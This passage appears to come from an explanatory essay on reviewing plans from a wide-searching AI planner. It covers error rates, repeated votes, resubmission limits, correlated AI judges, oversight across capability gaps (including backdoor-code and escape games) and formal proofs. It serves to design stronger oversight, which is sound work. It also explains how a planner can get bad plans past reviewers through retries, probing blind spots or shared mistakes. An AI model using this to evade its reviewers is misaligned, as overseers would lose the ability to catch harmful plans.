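Suppose a district accepts a 1% chance of carrying out a bad plan. In the running example, the reviewer passes 8% of bad plans, and picking at random from the approved plans barely meets this target. When few approved plans are bad, the bad share is nearly proportional to the false approval rate, α.

If the planner always prefers bad plans, its chance of carrying one out is about N times that share, so α has to fall as 1/N. In the earlier example with exponential scores, the chance grows with √N, so α has to fall as 1/√N. If the planner's score is unrelated to whether a plan is bad, α can stay the same. The table gives the highest α that keeps the risk at 1%.

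| Approved plans compared (N) | Planner always prefers bad plans | Exponential scores, bad plans' mean twice as high | Score unrelated to badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0008% | 0.09% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000008% | 0.009% | 8% |

These figures assume that the reviewer judges the planner's favourites, which may be unusual, as well as any other bad plan.

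The target also tightens when good plans become rarer. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model AI systems that search for discoveries, keep whatever a checker accepts and train on it. To keep the bad share among newly accepted results at or below f, the checker needs

α ≤ τ × (g/b) × f/(1 − f)

where τ is the chance that a good result passes, b is the fraction of proposals that are bad and g is the fraction that are good and not found before. If all good results pass and f is 1%, α can be about 1% when half the proposals are good and new. When only one in a thousand is, α can be no more than about 0.001%. A checker that worked well on the easy discoveries may therefore let in mostly errors once those run out.

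### Repeating the review

If the errors are random, even the strictest targets in the table take few reviews per plan to meet. Suppose every bad plan has an 8% chance of passing each review, every good plan has an 88% chance, and the reviews are independent. If the planner always prefers bad plans, a majority vote over 9 reviews per plan is enough for N = 100, 15 per plan for N = 10,000, and 23 per plan for N = 1,000,000. The same votes pass nearly all the good plans.

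The bound in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* allows for much worse reviewers, who pass a bad plan up to a third of the time. Under this bound, covering 1,000 candidates takes 209 reviews per plan, and covering a million with the same 1% risk takes 333, or 60% more. The bound overstates the number of reviews needed, since an exact calculation for 1,000 candidates gives about 155.

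Requiring unanimous approval takes even fewer reviews. With the 8% reviewer, five approvals in a row meet the target for 10,000 plans, and seven meet it for a million. Since one rejection rules a plan out, most bad plans need only one review. But only 53% of good plans would pass five reviews and 41% would pass seven, so this rule suits a planner that can easily replace a rejected plan.

Independent errors also make it dangerous to let the planner try again. If a bad plan passes one review in four, and the planner may submit it three times and needs only one approval, the plan will be approved 58% of the time. Requiring a majority of three reviews would cut that to 16%. Even with an α of 8%, a plan that can be submitted nine times is more likely than not to pass.

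Somebody therefore has to count the attempts. The 1,000 candidates in the bound include the rejected ones, and a new version with only cosmetic changes is another attempt with the same plan. A reviewer who keeps ordering extra reviews of a close case until the majority approves creates the same problem, so the number of reviews has to be fixed beforehand.

The reviewer also has to choose what to check at random for each plan. Suppose a reviewer secretly picks one of 40 villages and checks the maintenance budget only there, and the planner submits plans that each pay for maintenance in just one village. If the reviewer checks the same village every time, a planner that tries each village in turn is certain to pass by its 40th plan. If the reviewer picks a village at random for each plan, each plan has a 1 in 40 chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 40 plans passes is about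 64%. Picking again each time stops the planner from learning by elimination, but the number of attempts still has to be limited.

### Errors that a vote makes permanent

Majority voting can't catch a bad plan if every review misses its flaw. For other plans, it makes the more likely verdict even more likely, which helps if that verdict is right and harms if it is wrong.

Suppose that one bad plan in ten is convincing enough to pass 60% of reviews, and the other nine pass only 2.2%. The average is still 8%. Requiring a majority of nine reviews rejects nearly all the unconvincing plans but passes 73% of the convincing ones, so α falls slightly, to 7.3%. With a very large number of reviews, all the convincing plans pass, and α rises to 10%. If each good plan has an 88% chance of passing a single review, bad plans make up 1% of approved plans with one review, 0.8% with nine, and 1.1% with a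 very large number.

Iyengar proves exactly when this happens. Let F₁ be the chance that a bad plan passes one review and Fₖ the chance that it passes a majority of k, and define T₁ and Tₖ in the same way for good plans. Going from one review to k raises the bad share among approved plans if and only if

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

so a higher false approval rate isn't harmful in itself. It does harm only if the vote helps bad plans by a larger factor than it helps good ones. In the example, the limits are 1.25 for bad plans and 1.14 for good ones.

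Iyengar also measured both factors by picking one of eight AI judges at random for each vote. On the MATH-500 problems, where a third of the wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges, using nine votes instead of one raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and acceptance of correct answers by a smaller factor, from 93.1% to 95.5%. The extra votes increased the bad share on 61% of the problems, though its average hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra votes cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and reduced the bad share on 86% of the questions. With 64 candidate answers per question, the system then submitted a correct one 4.8 percentage points more often.

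A developer can test whether combining reviewers' votes will help by having them judge the same known bad plans several times. Voting will help if different plans pass each time. If the same plans keep passing, the money is better spent on another kind of check.

### AI reviewers that share mistakes

A different AI model might catch what the first one misses, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

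The similarity between planner and reviewer matters too. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will approve it when another model gives it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, they also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

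One can express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been on fewer than one. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 91% of the time. Standard methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

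Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and people disagreed about many of the items. But the panel was also worth only two judges on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used the same test on newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. The table also shows groups that include small "open-weight" models, which anyone can download.

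| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those 3 and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The judges from three companies erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If their correlation of 0.56 also held for false approvals, adding a second reviewer with an α of 8% and requiring both to approve would reduce α only to 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if the reviewers were independent. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was 0.07, which would reduce α to 1.2% if the second reviewer were equally accurate. But the open-weight models are much less accurate. Adding them made the group more independent, but its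 majority vote was less accurate than that of the three best judges alone. On a second test, about safety, the mixed group did better than those three, scoring 71% against 68%.

The better judges make more correlated errors but share fewer mistakes in total. Based on the averages in the table, two of the three best judges would both be wrong on about 5% of items, compared with about 16% for two open-weight judges. Better reviewers therefore reduce blind spots, but a second reviewer of the same quality adds less. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the high correlation, since every good judge will seem to make the same mistake when the key is wrong.

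Even so, a panel can't get α anywhere near 0.0008% if all its members overlook the same flaw in a few bad plans out of a hundred. Changing the instructions or retraining a model does little to prevent this. Hossain and colleagues found that two judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of almost 0.4.

### Reviewers weaker than the planner

The planner may also be more capable than any reviewer that people trust. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well oversight works across such a gap by having language models of different strengths play games in which one side tried to evade oversight and the other tried to stop it. In Backdoor Code, for example, one model hid a fault in a program that the other inspected. In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers and the overseer had to decide which was right.

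The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They then calculated the chance that oversight would succeed at every link in a chain that starts with a trusted model and has each model oversee a somewhat stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of links, the chance was 52% for Debate, 14% for Mafia (a game about finding a secret enemy), 10% for Backdoor Code, and 9% for Wargames (in which an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company). Larger gaps made success less likely.

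The fifth premise depends on which side gains more as models improve. In Debate, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were no harder to judge, so the overseer gained more. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked at all. Their working faults were no more likely to get past the inspector than a weaker model's. So the stronger planners submitted more bad plans, but α stayed about the same.

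The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how much a reviewer would have to improve. Each 400 points the reviewer gains on its opponent cuts the odds of being fooled by a factor of ten. To offset a search 100 times as wide, the reviewer would need to gain about 800 points if the planner always prefers bad plans, and about 400 in the exponential example. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the games, which used simple tasks and models that are now old. The opponents in the games were also trying to fool the overseer, which a cost-minimizing planner need not do.

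### Spending more on each plan

A reviewer can also take more time. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest a simple cost model, in which spending w on each candidate gives a false approval rate of

α(w) = α₀ (w/w₀)^(−a)

where α₀ is the rate at a reference cost w₀ and a describes how quickly extra effort pays off. If α has to fall as 1/N, the cost per plan has to grow as N^(1/a). For a search 10,000 times as wide, this means 10,000 times the effort per plan if a = 1, and 100 times if a = 2. In the exponential example, the figures are 100 and 10. All of this is far more expensive than repeated review under random errors, where the cost grows only with the logarithm of N.

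Nobody has measured *a* for plan review, and its value depends on how the money is spent. A reviewer who spends ten times as long on the same checklist still won't find arsenic, so for that flaw *a* is practically zero. A geologist paid to inspect the site might find it at once.

A reviewer who wants to limit costs may also choose to let the share of bad results rise. For cases where checking costs much less than generating candidates, Avestimehr and colleagues estimate how much checking gives the most reliable discoveries for the money. With a = 1, a hundredfold drop in the supply of good new candidates justifies only ten times as much checking. That cuts α by a factor of ten, so each good result still comes with ten times as many bad ones as before.

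On the other hand, expensive review can limit the search. If every proposal has to be reviewed and review is the main expense, spending ten times as much on each review leaves money for only a tenth as many proposals. Against a planner that always prefers bad plans, better review and fewer proposals both reduce the risk, together by a factor of about 100 if a = 1. But this doesn't work if the planner ranks a million drafts privately and submits only the best few.

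### Stricter standards and better information

Raising the passing mark adds no work to each review, but it rejects more good plans. In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, raising the mark from 1 to 3 cuts the share of bad plans that pass from 6% to 0.03%, and the share of good plans that pass from 42% to 3.4%. The planner then needs about 59 proposals for each approval instead of about 4. An AI system that can write plans with little effort can easily produce that many.

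With few attempts, a strict standard can do more harm than good. Iyengar studied an AI reviewer that scored software patches between 0 and 1. When the programming agent had one attempt per issue, requiring a minimum score of 0.5 lowered the share of issues it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after the reviewer rejected a correct patch. Iyengar's method for choosing the minimum score left out the reviewer when the agent had one attempt, set a low minimum for two attempts, and set a higher one for four or more.

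Stricter review can also increase the share of approved plans that are bad when the errors come from a blind spot. Suppose the 8 bad plans approved in the running example all contain arsenic, which isn't on the reviewer's checklist, and the reviewer raises the standard for everything that is. If this halves the number of good plans that pass, from 792 to 396, and the 8 bad plans still pass, the bad share doubles from 1% to about 2%.

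*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a cautious form of oversight for AI agents, with formal guarantees. It uses conformal methods, which set a threshold from cases whose outcomes are known. Such guarantees normally require new cases to resemble the old ones, but a planner that searches widely tends to pick plans unlike the earlier cases.

Telling the reviewer how many plans the planner compared takes less effort than any of these measures. In the exponential example, the same approved plan has a 3% chance of being bad if it is the best of 10 and a 55% chance if it is the best of 10,000. A reviewer who knows this number can demand more reviews in the second case, or lower the plan's rating as in the Bayesian correction. The number has to include drafts that the planner discarded privately, and it is hard to define for a planner that improves one plan step by step.

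Showing the reviewer a few randomly chosen approved plans next to the favourite may help more. If 99% of approved plans for the wells include $2 million for maintenance and the cheapest one doesn't, the comparison shows the reviewer a missing item that nobody had thought to ask about. Such a comparison wouldn't have revealed the arsenic in Bangladesh, because none of the plans would have included a test for it.

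### Proofs and exact checks

For some tasks, one can prove that the reviewer has no blind spots. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* gives the example of checking whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B, with entries of 0 or 1 and arithmetic modulo 2. The checker picks a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv, which takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with a probability of at most one half, whatever the mistake, so the checker's errors are all random. After 24 tests, α is below 0.000008%, the table's limit for a million plans.

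Formal proof strengthens review further, because a proof checker such as Lean almost never approves an incorrect proof of a formal statement. There is therefore no need to limit how widely the planner searches.

The formal specification has to cover everything that matters, though. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* describes a program that should return the item at a given position in a list of three, and a default value for any position outside the list. One faulty repair returns the last item for position −1. It passes four tests, none of which uses a negative number, but fails a check of all eight positions from −3 to 4. If the specification had covered only positions from 0 upwards, a proof would have certified the faulty program as correct.

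Parts of a plan for village wells can be stated this exactly. A computer can verify that the budget adds up, that every pump has money for repairs each year and that no household is more than 500 metres from a well. It can't prove that the groundwater is safe, because that depends on measurements, and somebody has to decide what to measure. Once the reviewer adds a budget for arsenic tests to the formal requirements, no plan without one can be approved, however many plans are searched.
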